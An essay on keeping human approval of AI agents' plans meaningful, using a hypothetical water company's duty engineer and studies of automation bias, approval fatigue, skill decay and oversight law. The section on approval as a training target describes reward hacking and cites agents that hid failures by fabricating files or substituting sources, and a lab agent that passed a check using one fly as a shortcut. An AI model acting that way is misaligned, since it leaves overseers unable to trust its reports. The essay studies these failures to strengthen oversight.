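Citations may help people judge an AI's answer, since they can open the sources. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 dermatology doctors answer 16 questions each. The doctors then saw an AI's answer with its sources, rated whether each source supported it, and could change their own answer. Their average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

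In 48 cases, the doctor's first answer was right and the AI's was wrong. When the doctor judged that none of the sources supported the AI's answer, the doctor kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases. When at least one source seemed to support it, the doctor kept the right answer in only 8 of 23. The sources were not assigned at random, and a wrong answer that has a plausible source may be harder to reject even if the source isn't shown. Ignoring the sources would not solve the problem, because the AI was right on 92.9% of questions when most of the doctors rating them found a supporting source, and on 65.8% when they did not.

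So better explanations help on average, but they help least when a wrong plan comes with evidence that looks good. The closed valve is an example, because the log shows it as open.

### Answering before reading

The best-known alternative is to make people think before they see the advice. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed 199 online participants photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had less. One group worked without AI. Two groups immediately saw a simulated AI's suggestion and explanation, and one of these also saw the AI's confidence when it was low. Of the other three groups, one had to ask for the suggestion, one had to wait 30 seconds for it, and one had to record an answer before seeing it and then decide whether to change that answer.

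As a group, people who had to ask for the suggestion, wait for it or answer before seeing it relied on wrong suggestions significantly less than those who saw everything at once. They still followed some wrong suggestions on meals they would have got right alone. They also disliked the designs that worked best. The benefit was greater for people who enjoy effortful thinking. Because the main comparison combines the three designs, it provides little evidence about the effect of recording an answer first.

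Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* reports that three interventions of this type failed to reduce bias in a 373-participant study of psychiatric violence-risk decisions. *Who Does What?* (2026), a paper on the roles people give to language models in decisions, cites work suggesting that forced thinking can worsen automation bias.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, compared showing doctors the AI's analysis before and after they wrote their own. They gave 70 US doctors an hour to work through up to six written cases with a version of GPT-4 set up for joint diagnosis. The AI gave its analysis first for 27 of the doctors, and the other 43 wrote their own first. The AI-first group scored 85% and the own-answer-first group 82%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, the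 AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher, which is less likely to be due to chance.

This counts against recording a view first, at least when the AI is usually right. GPT-4 alone scored 87% and doctors without it scored 75%, so doctors who moved towards its answer usually improved. But the researchers didn't deliberately include wrong advice, which the human decision-maker is there to catch.

Answering first took 688 seconds per case, compared with 631, but the 57-second difference could be due to chance. It grew to 92 seconds when the researchers left out six doctors who hadn't followed the instructions. Over 30 packages, answering first would take an extra 29 to 46 minutes of a shift.

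The trial also found that showing the AI the doctor's answer sometimes shifted the AI's own answer towards it, even when the AI had been instructed to disregard it. The researchers checked 58 cases to see whether the AI's list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses. It did in 48% of cases when the doctor had answered first and 3% when the AI had. At the water company, the agents should therefore finish the package before the engineer writes anything, and should not be able to revise it afterwards to match what the engineer wrote.

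How the company responds to a disagreement matters as much as collecting it. Suppose an engineer's first view conflicts with half of the seriously faulty packages and 5% of the sound ones. Over 200 shifts, that makes 30 conflicts with faulty packages and 297 with sound ones, so the engineer's objection is right about one time in 11. If the company refused every package the engineer disagreed with, it would turn down 297 sound packages to stop 30 faulty ones. Making a specific check each time instead, such as a call to the crew, would take 327 checks to find 30 serious faults, which seems worthwhile.

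Mitchell and colleagues point out that a recorded view also leaves evidence. The company's log couldn't show whether an engineer had thought about an approval or given it by reflex. If the engineer writes a note beforehand, a supervisor can at least see what the engineer expected and whether the package changed that view. Writing "looks fine" 30 times a shift suggests that the engineer isn't giving each decision much thought.

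### Evidence, options and the case against

The agents could go further and show the evidence without any recommendation, so that the person has nothing to anchor on. Few studies have tested this directly. In the icing experiment with pilots, a wrong display did less harm when it indicated where the ice was than when it gave commands. *AI Watchdog* describes a study in which people who saw part of an AI's solution relied less on wrong answers than people who saw no explanation, but showing the complete solution worked even better. That fits the five studies on explanations, because a person can check a complete solution line by line.

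This suggests delaying the plan instead of withholding it. The engineer would see the maintenance request and the current readings, and write down an initial view before opening the full plan. That would add a few minutes, whereas if the plan were withheld, the engineer would have to write a new one.

If the agents offer several plans, each should come with the case against it. The system that Everett and colleagues built similarly showed a table of possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each. Both groups had access to the table, so the trial can't isolate its effect. An earlier trial with the same cases had found no significant benefit from ordinary GPT-4. GPT-4 alone scored about as well in both trials, so the structured layout may have helped. But the doctors in the later trial were also more used to AI. Only 8% were first-time users, compared with 32% in the earlier one.

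The company also has to be content to carry out any of the options, because presenting two feeble plans beside a good one amounts to recommending the good one. The company could count how often engineers choose each position on the list. If nobody has picked the third plan in 200 shifts, the plans listed third are not real options.

An easier way to get the case against a plan is to have the reader supply part of it. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 214 people who reviewed AI plans, and the drafts based on them, for five writing tasks. Three of the plans contained a deliberate error: a wrong step, a missing step or some irrelevant steps. Everyone first judged whether the output was ready to use. One group then clicked to proceed, while another chose a step and named an assumption behind it.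 A third group picked the most critical step and described what would happen if it failed or changed, and a fourth did both exercises.

Naming an assumption reduced over-reliance most, and it did not increase mental load. Combining the exercises seemed ineffective or even harmful. Participants nonetheless thought the what-if exercise was more helpful. Buçinca and colleagues also found that people disliked what worked, so a company probably shouldn't choose between prompts by asking staff which they prefer. These were low-stakes writing tasks, but "the valve is open" is an assumption behind a step, so naming assumptions directs the engineer to the kind of thing they need to check.

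### Data and critics the agents did not choose

To test that assumption, an engineer needs data that doesn't come from the justification. *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction* (Wickens, 2021) describes research with 48 people with air traffic control experience. An aid told them how to keep aircraft apart. It was always right for several blocks, then recommended a move that would bring an aircraft into conflict with a different one. Half of the participants also had a side-view display of the aircraft's heights, which the ordinary radar picture did not show.

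The extra display greatly reduced the damage from that first failure. It also improved situation awareness and slightly improved routine performance. Wickens calls this a possible "free lunch", because the aid did as much work as before. But the results combine two experiments, and Wickens says the full experiment has not yet been done.

The display also showed the dimension on which the aid was wrong, but a water company won't know in advance where the next mistake will be. It could start from its past incidents and give the engineer the raw pressure on both sides of any valve a plan depends on, even if the agents didn't use it. Access to the readings won't be enough by itself, since many of the life-support students who followed wrong advice had opened the readings that contradicted it.

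Another possibility is a second system or person whose job is to argue against the plan. In the closest trial, other models only rated the advice, which is less demanding than arguing against it. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports on 72 doctors who could consult ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, three with deliberate errors. Some of the doctors, chosen at random, saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical rating with a traffic light, based on the average judgment of three models from different families. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

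This is some of the best evidence for any of these designs, because the experiment was randomised and used wrong advice from a fairly recent model. It can't separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the benchmark figure. The light takes the reader seconds to check, but it is also one more piece of advice, and a green light on a faulty package could make things worse.

Three models given the same log would all show green for the closed valve. A human critic who knows only what the engineer knows may do no better, as when the pipeline supervisors in Edmonton agreed with the wrong diagnosis. The company would gain more from a critic with different information, such as the repair crews' work orders, than from a cleverer critic who has only the log.

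### When approval becomes the target

Packages may also change in appearance over time if someone uses the engineer's approvals to improve the agents. Mitchell and colleagues warn of this feedback loop, in which training on tired people's approvals favours confident summaries and oversimplified plans that are easy to skim.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a tired engineer approves 99% of sound packages and 97% of faulty ones, but sends back one in ten of those that are hard to read. Fixing a faulty plan raises its chance of approval by 2 percentage points, and only one package in 100 has a serious fault. Making a hard-to-read page easy to read raises the chance by up to 10 points, and every package has a page that could be hard to read. Training on these approvals would therefore mostly improve the writing rather than the plans.

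This happens, even if nobody intends it, whenever what the developer measures (approval) differs from what the company wants (a sound plan that someone has examined). Mitchell and colleagues warn that the human rater can become "the exploitable part of the reward channel". The general problem is known as *reward hacking*, in which a system raises its score without doing what the score is meant to measure. Owen and Bye think the repeated training runs in Epoch's test were probably an example, though the score there came from a benchmark rather than a person.

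Some evidence supports parts of the loop, but not the whole. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which users preferred models that validated them, and other research in which agents hid failures by fabricating files or substituting sources. They also suggest tracking whether an agent's output becomes more confident or easier to skim as its reviewer shows signs of tiredness. This idea is new and untested.

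More practically, they advise using approvals for training only after checking them against an independent measure of how good the oversight was. The water company could ask its supplier whether approvals feed into training, and provide better signals, such as whether the pressure held and what a second engineer thought of a sample of packages. Even without training, the company might create a milder version of the loop if it gives the agents previously approved packages as examples to copy.

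### The same package, shown twice

In the pumping-station shutdown with the closed valve, the usual layout of the package puts "Recommended" at the top, followed by a short summary, a graph of the predicted pressure, the commands for the control system and an approval button. The engineer reads that the station will stop at 22:00, the second reservoir will feed the district, and the pressure will stay above the minimum all night. The engineer then sees that the graph stays above the minimum and confirms that the commands match the plan. The summary, graph and commands agree because they all come from the same log. After four minutes the engineer approves the package and runs the commands, and that night the district loses pressure.

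In the redesigned version, the package opens with the maintenance request, a map and the live readings. Before going further, the engineer has to write how they would supply the district and what could go wrong. They write that they would use the second reservoir through the eastern main and would want to know what the repair crews have been doing there. This takes three minutes, and the agents cannot see the note.

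Two plans then appear, neither marked as recommended. One uses the eastern main, and the objection listed against it is that it depends on a valve whose position nobody has confirmed for nine days. The other uses the western main and would leave about 400 homes with low pressure until morning. The engineer prefers the first plan and has to name one assumption behind it. They choose the valve and open the raw pressure readings from either side of it. The two sets of readings were close together until mid-morning and have been moving apart since.

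A second system, which reads work orders instead of the log, shows amber because a crew had a job in that street today. The engineer phones the crew, learns that the valve is closed, and refuses the plan. The company records the first view, the refusal and the reason, and corrects the log.

The example was set up so that the redesign would work. Without a pressure sensor beyond the valve or a work order for the job, the engineer would have had only their own unease to go on and might have approved the plan anyway. The redesigned version also takes about 11 minutes per package, so 30 packages would take up five and a half hours of an eight-hour shift, even if none needed a longer investigation.

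## Giving the decider enough time and the authority to refuse

Handovers, meals, alarms and phone calls might leave the engineer 360 minutes of an eight-hour shift for packages, or 12 minutes for each of the 30. That is just enough time for the redesigned screen when nothing looks wrong. Suppose a proper check takes 25 minutes, because the engineer also phones the crew, waits for a call back and compares the raw readings with the plan. The engineer can do 14 of these in a shift, which leaves no time for the other 16 packages.

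Half a check can catch far fewer than half the errors that a full check would. When time is short, most people would probably spend some time on every package and cut the slowest steps, and the slowest step here is the phone call. An engineer who reads each package carefully for 12 minutes but never phones anyone could miss every valve that a crew closed without logging it.

### How approval becomes automatic

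*Approval fatigue* means that people who have to approve many requests stop paying close attention to them. Some of the best figures on it come from Claude Code, a coding agent that used to ask its users by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reported that users accepted 93% of these requests. The figure was 97% by August 2026, when *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announced that software would take over most of the approvals.

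A high approval rate proves little, because most of the requests were probably harmless. Users rejected 39% of the plans the same agent showed them, which suggests that people do push back on what the agent should do next. But they may have rejected those plans only because they wanted something else, so the 39% doesn't show that they would have noticed a dangerous plan.

Anthropic also ran an experiment in which a research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers. The testers knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it would measure. In each session, the vendor replaced one permission request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests.

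An automatic classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, and the testers caught only six that it missed. If a person had reviewed everything the classifier let through, the number of blocked commands would have risen to 943.

Anthropic published these results to justify a change to its own product, and the testers were not risking projects of their own. People who reach 50 requests in a session may also click faster than others from the start, so fatigue may not explain the whole decline. But the 17% is perhaps more worrying for the water company, because most testers approved a clearly dangerous command before they had much chance to get tired.

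A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off, and about half of active command-line users had written rules to let some commands run without a prompt. Engineers in a control room could similarly bypass checks by sharing logins or writing scripts that click through the screens.

Experienced developers also take shortcuts when they review finished work. Besides judging an agent's output by its plan, the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed treated passing tests as proof that code was correct, skimmed summaries for anything odd, and trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know. One had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, and said of the code, "I reviewed every line and they looked legit." Another felt safer when two different agents agreed. The researchers see these habits as a reasonable response to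 having too much to review. That seems fair, but an engineer who relies on them will miss any fault that neither the tests nor the summaries reveal.

A correct result can also hide a bad method. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes an example from fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, where staff were testing agents on ordinary research tasks. One task was to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and with it off, by averaging each fly's speed and then averaging across the flies. The agent used a single fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to be close to the average, so the answer fell within the permitted range and passed. The team found the error only when they traced how the agent had reached its answer.

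The water company could have the same problem if its agents estimated a district's demand from one well-metered street. The plan might work tonight but fail on the first hot day. Tracing the method takes time, however, and the biologists found the substitution because evaluating agents was their job. Passi and Singh also describe a system of five agents that exchanged 90 messages to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The log was 7,230 words long and would take about half an hour to read at 240 words a minute.

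### Cigna's batch denials

Qualified people can end up approving a machine's output without looking at it. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on how doctors at Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, denied certain claims. Software compared the procedure on each bill with the patient's diagnosis and flagged the bills that didn't match Cigna's list. A company doctor then signed the denials in batches. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," a former Cigna doctor said. According to internal records, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in that time.

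At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours. At five minutes each, they would take 25,000 hours, or roughly two months of full-time work for 78 doctors. The former executive who developed the system told ProPublica that reviewing each denial by hand would mean hiring many more doctors. He was probably right, which explains why doctors still signed the denials after they had stopped reviewing them.

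Cigna first called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. In a fuller reply, Cigna said it used the process for about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, after the patient had received them, and that doctors could resubmit a denied claim with a corrected code. It also said that the software only matched codes and involved no AI, that it automatically paid 94% of the claims it checked, and that medical directors had no incentive to deny the rest.

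The 94% figure describes claims that the software paid without a doctor, so it doesn't address the main criticism. The 1.2-second figure is for claims the software did not pay, and Cigna's reply doesn't include a time per claim for those.

Patients sued in July 2023. A judge has since rejected some of their claims as too late, and ruled that three plaintiffs lacked standing to argue that the process had denied their treatment, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. A *Joint Stipulation* (2026) filed in August with the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California shows that the two sides were still questioning witnesses and proposed to finish their written arguments on class certification in March 2027.

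### Making the checks fit

The water company can better match the work to the available time in five ways. To compare them, suppose a proper check stops 90% of serious faults and a quick look stops 10%, slightly fewer than Anthropic's testers did. The agents still produce 60 seriously faulty packages over 200 shifts, unless the company cuts the number of packages.

| Arrangement | Proper checks per shift | Faulty packages carried out over 200 shifts |
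|---|---|---|
| One engineer checks 14 packages at random | 14 of 30 | 32 |
| The company drops ten packages per shift | 14 of 20 | 14 |
| The engineer checks the 14 riskiest, which include 80% of the faulty ones | 14 of 30 | 16 |
| The engineer checks related packages in groups of three | 25 of 30 | 14 |
| Software shortens a proper check to 17 minutes | 21 of 30 | 20 |
| A second engineer takes half the packages | 28 of 30 | 9 |

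Dropping packages works well considering how little effort it takes. Agents can propose changes with almost no effort, so the number of proposals depends largely on how someone has configured them. Many packages might only adjust pump times to save a little electricity. The company could set a limit based on the engineer's time, letting the agents submit up to 14 of their most useful proposals per shift. Emergencies would have to be exempt from that limit.

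Sorting works only if the company can tell which packages are risky. It should look at how many people a mistake would affect and whether anyone could undo it. An engineer can stop a pump that started too early but can't recall contaminated water that people have already drunk. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, recommends sorting with fixed rules. If a language model did the sorting, hostile text in its input could cause it to label a dangerous action low-risk. The guidance offers no data to support this recommendation, but it seems sensible.

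Fixed rules would probably class the pumping-station shutdown as routine, since the company has done many like it and can restart the station. The engineer should therefore also properly check a few randomly chosen low-risk packages. The record should show that the rest got only a quick look.

Grouping saves time when the same evidence settles several packages. Mitchell and colleagues suggest letting an agent finish a logical unit of work before reviewing it as a whole. In the table, the first package in each group takes 25 minutes and the other two take eight minutes each, because one call to the crew covers all three. Cigna's doctors also worked in batches, but a batch of 50 unrelated patients has no shared evidence to check. Grouping also adds risk, because one wrong answer about a valve would affect three packages.

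Software should do the checks that need no judgment, such as confirming that the commands name the same valves as the plan, or looking for open work orders on any pipe the plan uses. It will do these as well on the thirtieth package as on the first. It is weaker when the answer depends on what somebody meant. In Anthropic's earlier tests, the classifier let through 17% of 52 dangerous actions from real sessions. In most of the misses the company examined, it detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to.

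A well-chosen plot can also reduce the time a person needs for a check. A scientist in Passi and Singh's laboratory plotted the positions of a fly's left and right front legs, which should alternate as it walks. If they didn't, something had gone wrong earlier in the analysis. The water company might similarly plot the water entering and leaving a district. But the fly plot could still look right when every label was one video frame out, so this kind of check finds some faults quickly but can miss others.

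Of the options in the table, adding a second engineer helps most, but it costs an extra salary on every shift. The two engineers would need to split the packages, because if they both checked the same ones, each might rely on the other. Even then, they would be 30 minutes short, because 30 proper checks take 750 minutes and two engineers have 720.

Combining remedies may be cheaper. If the company dropped ten packages and software shortened each check to 17 minutes, one engineer could check the remaining 20 in 340 minutes. Only four faulty packages would get through in 200 shifts. This assumes the twentieth check is as good as the first, and the results from Anthropic's testers give some reason to doubt that. Mitchell and colleagues recommend enforced breaks and rotation between tasks for this reason, but both would use up some of the engineer's 360 minutes.

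### What refusing costs the engineer

An engineer with enough time may still approve a package they doubt, because approval takes one click. Refusal might mean writing a report, calling the planning office, rebooking the maintenance crew and reviewing a new version later. The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed complained about re-reviewing in particular. After sending code back, they felt they had to reread all of it in case the agent had changed something else. If a refusal takes half an hour, the engineer loses the time to check another package properly.

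The company should make refusing a package as easy as approving it. Each choice could require one line of explanation, and a refusal could put the package on hold and pass the remaining work to a planner. Ordinary software should then compare the new version with the old one and highlight every change, so that the engineer doesn't have to rely on the agents' description of the changes.

AWS recommends that if nobody answers a request in time, the system should pass it to someone else or fall back on a safe default, usually blocking the action. Blocking would be fine for planned maintenance but could be disastrous for a burst main, where doing nothing also causes damage. The company needs to choose the safe default for each type of job before an engineer has to refuse one.

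Output targets can penalize refusal even when nobody intends it. Cigna's medical directors received monthly scorecards showing how fast they cleared these cases, according to ProPublica. The water company could penalize refusal less obviously by counting refusals that turned out to be unnecessary. In the earlier example, an engineer whose first view conflicted with a package was right about one time in 11. Putting the package on hold to make a phone call was still sensible each time, but about ten of every 11 holds would count against the engineer. Requiring a quota of refusals would be no better, since engineers could meet it by refusing harmless packages. A supervisor should judge a refusal by what the engineer could have known at the time.

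Mitchell and colleagues also advise that the person who oversees an agent should not benefit from approving its output. Users of coding agents usually break this rule, because the person who approves the code also wants the feature finished. At the water company, a bonus for completed maintenance would give the engineer a similar reason to approve. Replacing the engineer with a reviewer who has nothing to gain could make things worse if the reviewer knew less about the network, so it is probably better to keep the engineer and drop the bonus.

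The engineer's authority also has to be specific. Passi and Singh say that organisations should specify who can stop an agent, withdraw its access, demand that it repeat the work, or contest a result before anyone relies on it. The duty engineer should be able to refuse a package without a manager's permission. A manager who wants to go ahead anyway should have to execute the package under their own name.

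### Who gets the blame

Reserved execution leaves a clear record of which engineer executed each package. But if a plan fails, that record probably doesn't show who decided that one person could handle 30 packages, or who bought agents that rely on an incomplete log.

Madeleine Clare Elish described this problem in a 2019 paper, *Moral Crumple Zones*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the person nearest to an automated system can similarly absorb the blame when it fails, which protects the system and the organisations behind it. Control is spread across designers, managers and software, but people still tend to hold the person at the controls responsible. That person had the formal power to prevent the accident, so it is easy to say they should have used it.

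Passi and Singh apply the argument to AI agents. Builders and employers make many of the choices that determine whether a user can notice a failure, yet companies often describe the user as in control. A pause button doesn't help a user who can't tell when to press it, and the second mate in the cruise-ship accident Strauch discusses was in a similar position.

Elish's argument rests on case histories, including the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France flight 447, so it can't show how often blame falls on the wrong person. It also doesn't mean the engineer should never be answerable. The engineer has more reason to make the phone call if someone may ask about the decision later, just as the developer had more reason to read every line of code because colleagues depended on it.

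A fairer arrangement would hold people responsible for what they could control. The engineer could answer for skipping a check they had time to make, and the manager who set the workload could answer for checks skipped for lack of time. For this to work, the log should record how many packages were waiting at approval, what evidence the engineer could see, and whether the package was due for a proper check or only a quick look.

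### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act divides the duty of human oversight between the supplier of a high-risk system and the organisation that uses it. Article 14, which is mainly about design, requires suppliers to build the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret and override its output, and stop it. It also explicitly mentions automation bias. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

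These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July, and White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that it delayed most of the high-risk duties in Chapter III, which contains both articles. For stand-alone high-risk systems, including those in critical infrastructure, the duties now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, according to the National Law Review. For AI built into regulated products, they start on 2 August 2028, according to the trade body Leaseurope.

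The Act's list of high-risk uses includes safety components in the supply of water. An AI system that monitors pressure to prevent accidents would probably qualify. It is less clear whether agents that plan maintenance would qualify, so the water company would need legal advice on them.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Under guidelines that the EU's data-protection authorities adopted in 2018, an organisation can't avoid this rule through token human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data.

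Courts have considered how much a person actually contributes to a decision, not just whether one is formally involved. In 2023 Uber told the Amsterdam Court of Appeal that its staff had reviewed the cases in which it deactivated drivers' accounts for alleged fraud, but the court was not convinced that their role was much more than symbolic. Later that year, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score when deciding whether to give someone a contract. By that reasoning, an organisation can't always avoid the rule by adding a person at the end of the process.

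These cases would matter to a European insurer that worked as Cigna reportedly did, but they are of little use to the water company, because shutting a pumping station is not a decision about a particular person.

None of these rules sets a minimum time for a review or a maximum number of reviews per shift. Training in automation bias is also weak evidence that someone can resist it. The doctors in Pakistan had trained in evaluating AI output critically, and they still did worse when the AI's advice was flawed. The water company could have a qualified engineer, a training certificate, a stop button and a complete log, and still carry out 32 of its 60 faulty packages. To detect this, it would have to plant known faults and measure the engineer's catch rate, the share of faulty packages that the engineer stops.

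## Finding out which skills fade and how fast

An engineer who approves a package with a planted fault may have had too little time, may not have been trying, or may no longer be able to see what is wrong. The catch rate looks the same in each case, but hiring a second engineer would fix only the lack of time. To find out whether engineers are losing their judgment, the company has to test it separately, with the agents switched off and enough time allowed.

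### What the engineer must be able to do alone

Judging a package draws on five abilities, and the water company could test each of them without the agents.

| Ability | Test | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|
| State the current situation | Cover the screens mid-shift and ask which valves are shut and which reservoirs are filling | The answer matches the network |
| Diagnose | Show the readings from a past incident and ask for the cause | The right cause, and the reading that settled it |
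| Generate an alternative plan | Hand over a maintenance request and a map | A plan that a second engineer would be willing to carry out |
| Predict consequences | Ask what closing a certain valve will do to pressure over the next hour | A forecast close to what the hydraulic model gives |
| Spot a fault | Hand over a written plan that contains a known mistake | The engineer names the mistake, not just a vague doubt |

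The company can adapt this list by reviewing its past incidents and asking what somebody would have needed to know to prevent each one. For the closed valve, that includes knowing that crews sometimes forget to log their work, which hydraulics textbooks don't cover. The company should keep the five scores separate, because an average could hide the fact that an engineer who still finds mistakes in other people's plans can no longer write a plan.

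Entering commands by hand is not on the list because it did little to help people's judgment in the life-support experiment. The company should still test this skill, in case the agents fail and people have to enter commands themselves.

People also have to take the tests without help, which is hard to enforce. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports that in pilot studies for an experiment on programmers, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did after explicit warnings. The researchers switched to a different recruitment platform and checked screen recordings. Engineers whose jobs might depend on the result would have at least as much reason to cheat.

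### Why the first test has to come before the agents

Suppose the engineers score 70% on diagnosis a year after the agents arrive. That is a large loss if they scored 90% beforehand, but no loss if they scored 68%. Tests given after the agents arrive can't establish that earlier score.

Measuring skill before training makes it possible to estimate how much of the gain from training lasts. *Microsurgical skill decay in novices one year after training* compares beginners' performance before training, just after it and a year later. By then, they had kept an estimated 76% of their gain in speed and 68% of their reduction in errors, although the second figure is very uncertain (95% confidence interval 25% to 92%). The researchers couldn't estimate how much of the gain had lasted on two measures of how evenly the trainees placed their stitches, because the trainees had shown no clear gain on them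 after training.

Scores may fall below the baseline for reasons other than the agents. The network may have become more complicated that year, or the best engineer may have left. The company can estimate the agents' effect by introducing them in stages, for example to half of the engineers in January and the other half in July. If the first group's score falls from 84% to 75% by July and the second group's falls from 84% to 81%, the agents probably account for about six points of the first group's nine-point drop.

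In a small control room, these figures would be rough. If 12 engineers each diagnose ten cases and get about 80% right, chance could easily move the average by ten points between one round and the next. With 40 cases each, chance would move it by about five points. The company also needs new cases of similar difficulty for each round, or the engineers will improve by remembering the answers.

Many organisations already use agents. They can still test people's skills now and measure any further decline, and they may be able to find a comparison group in a control room that does not use agents yet. Old plans that engineers wrote by hand may also serve as a comparison, if someone is willing to score them without knowing who wrote them or when.

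### What faded in airline pilots

The most detailed evidence on which abilities fade comes from aviation. In 2014 Stephen Casner, a research psychologist at NASA, and three colleagues published an experiment with 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots had flown nearly 18,000 hours on average, mostly in aircraft with a computer that handles navigation. The researchers switched off different parts of the automation and counted errors large enough to matter on a real flight. A second pilot working for the researchers carried out tasks on request but offered no advice.

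| What the pilots did without the automation | Errors |
|---|---|
| Held the assigned course by hand on arrival | 1 of 48 (2%) |
| Held the assigned altitude by hand on arrival | 5 of 48 (10%) |
| Held the assigned speed by hand on arrival | 7 of 48 (15%) |
| Set the course for the final approach | 4 of 16 (25%) |
| Flew the published heading after abandoning the landing | 6 of 16 (38%) |
| Identified the point for abandoning the landing | 7 of 16 (44%) |

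The first three rows show errors in scanning the instruments and controlling the aircraft by hand. Pilots made somewhat fewer of these errors on arrival with the autopilot on, but the differences could be due to chance. They had kept these skills even though only two of the 16 ever practised flying with all the aids switched off. The main exception came after an abandoned landing, when pilots who steered by hand but left the automatic throttle on missed 12 of 32 speed assignments. They missed only two of 32 when they also controlled the thrust themselves.

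The last three rows show whether pilots could keep track of where they were and what came next without the navigation computer and its moving map. They used older radio beacons instead, which none of them still practised with. The pilots still knew how to use the equipment, since 15 of the 16 tuned the beacon correctly and 15 reached it without difficulty. They struggled later, when they had to consult the chart, work out their position and decide on the next step. Four pilots read an altitude off the chart, said it aloud and then failed to descend to it. Only one pilot flew the arrival, the approach and the abandoned landing without a navigation error.

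The researchers also disabled the system that normally tells the crew which instrument has failed, and introduced three failures. When one altimeter began to lag, all 16 pilots said something was wrong, but only 11 compared that altimeter with the others. Twelve pilots strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude, including all five who had not compared them. When the heading indicator was wrong, 15 pilots said so and nine worked out what the problem was. Pilots who sometimes practised with puzzling readings in their regular training did no better, possibly because that training covers only a few familiar failures.

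Casner and his colleagues asked the pilots roughly every two minutes what they were thinking about. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of .56). The researchers think pilots may keep their thinking skills if they follow what the computer is doing, and lose them if they don't. That is plausible, but the study had only 16 pilots, and the weaker navigators may simply have been the ones whose attention drifted.

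Nobody had tested these pilots on the same tasks before they spent years with automation, so finding the point for abandoning a landing may always have been harder for them than holding a course. But the researchers cite Mengelkoch and others (1971), who trained pilots until they were proficient, stopped them flying for four months, and then tested them again. The pilots' hand skills held up surprisingly well, while their recall of procedures and other thinking skills had deteriorated significantly.

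This pattern is more worrying for someone who approves packages than for someone who operates equipment. A pilot with rusty navigation can still fly the aircraft, which is a large part of the job. The duty engineer has to know the state of the network, notice when something doesn't fit, and check it against another source, and the pilots were weak at these tasks. An engineer could do perfectly in a drill on entering valve commands and still be weak at them too. Tests that score only whether someone notices a problem could also miss failures, because every pilot noticed the altimeter problem and most still flew to the wrong altitude.

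### How fast skills fade without use

In hundreds of experiments, researchers have trained people in a skill, left them without practice and tested them again. The newest meta-analysis, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), combines 1,344 results from 457 reports. It measures loss in standard deviations, the usual measure of how much people's scores differ. Accuracy fell by an average of 0.08 standard deviations for each month without use, and speed by 0.06. It took about six and a half months for people to lose half of the accuracy they had gained in training, and about 13 months to lose half of the speed.

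The meta-analysis builds on a dissertation by Tatel (2023), *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, which gives predictions for particular intervals.

| Time without use | Loss of accuracy (standard deviations) | Accuracy gain remaining | Loss of speed (standard deviations) | Speed gain remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.48 | 68% | 0.33 | 83% |
| 6 months | 0.72 | 52% | 0.52 | 72% |
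| 12 months | 1.18 | 20% | 0.90 | 52% |
| 24 months | 2.12 | None | 1.66 | 12% |

The percentages compare the loss with the average gain during training. For accuracy, that gain was 1.49 standard deviations, so a loss of 0.72 after six months leaves 0.77, or 52% of the gain. A loss of one standard deviation would take someone from the 90th percentile of newly trained people to about the 61st.

These predictions are averages, and individual results vary widely. The length of the gap accounted for only about 14% of the variation in accuracy results. The microsurgery trainees, for example, kept about two thirds of their reduction in errors after a year, compared with 20% in the table. The later rows also rest on little data, because only 14 of the 493 intervals in the dissertation were longer than a year, while more than a quarter were two days or shorter.

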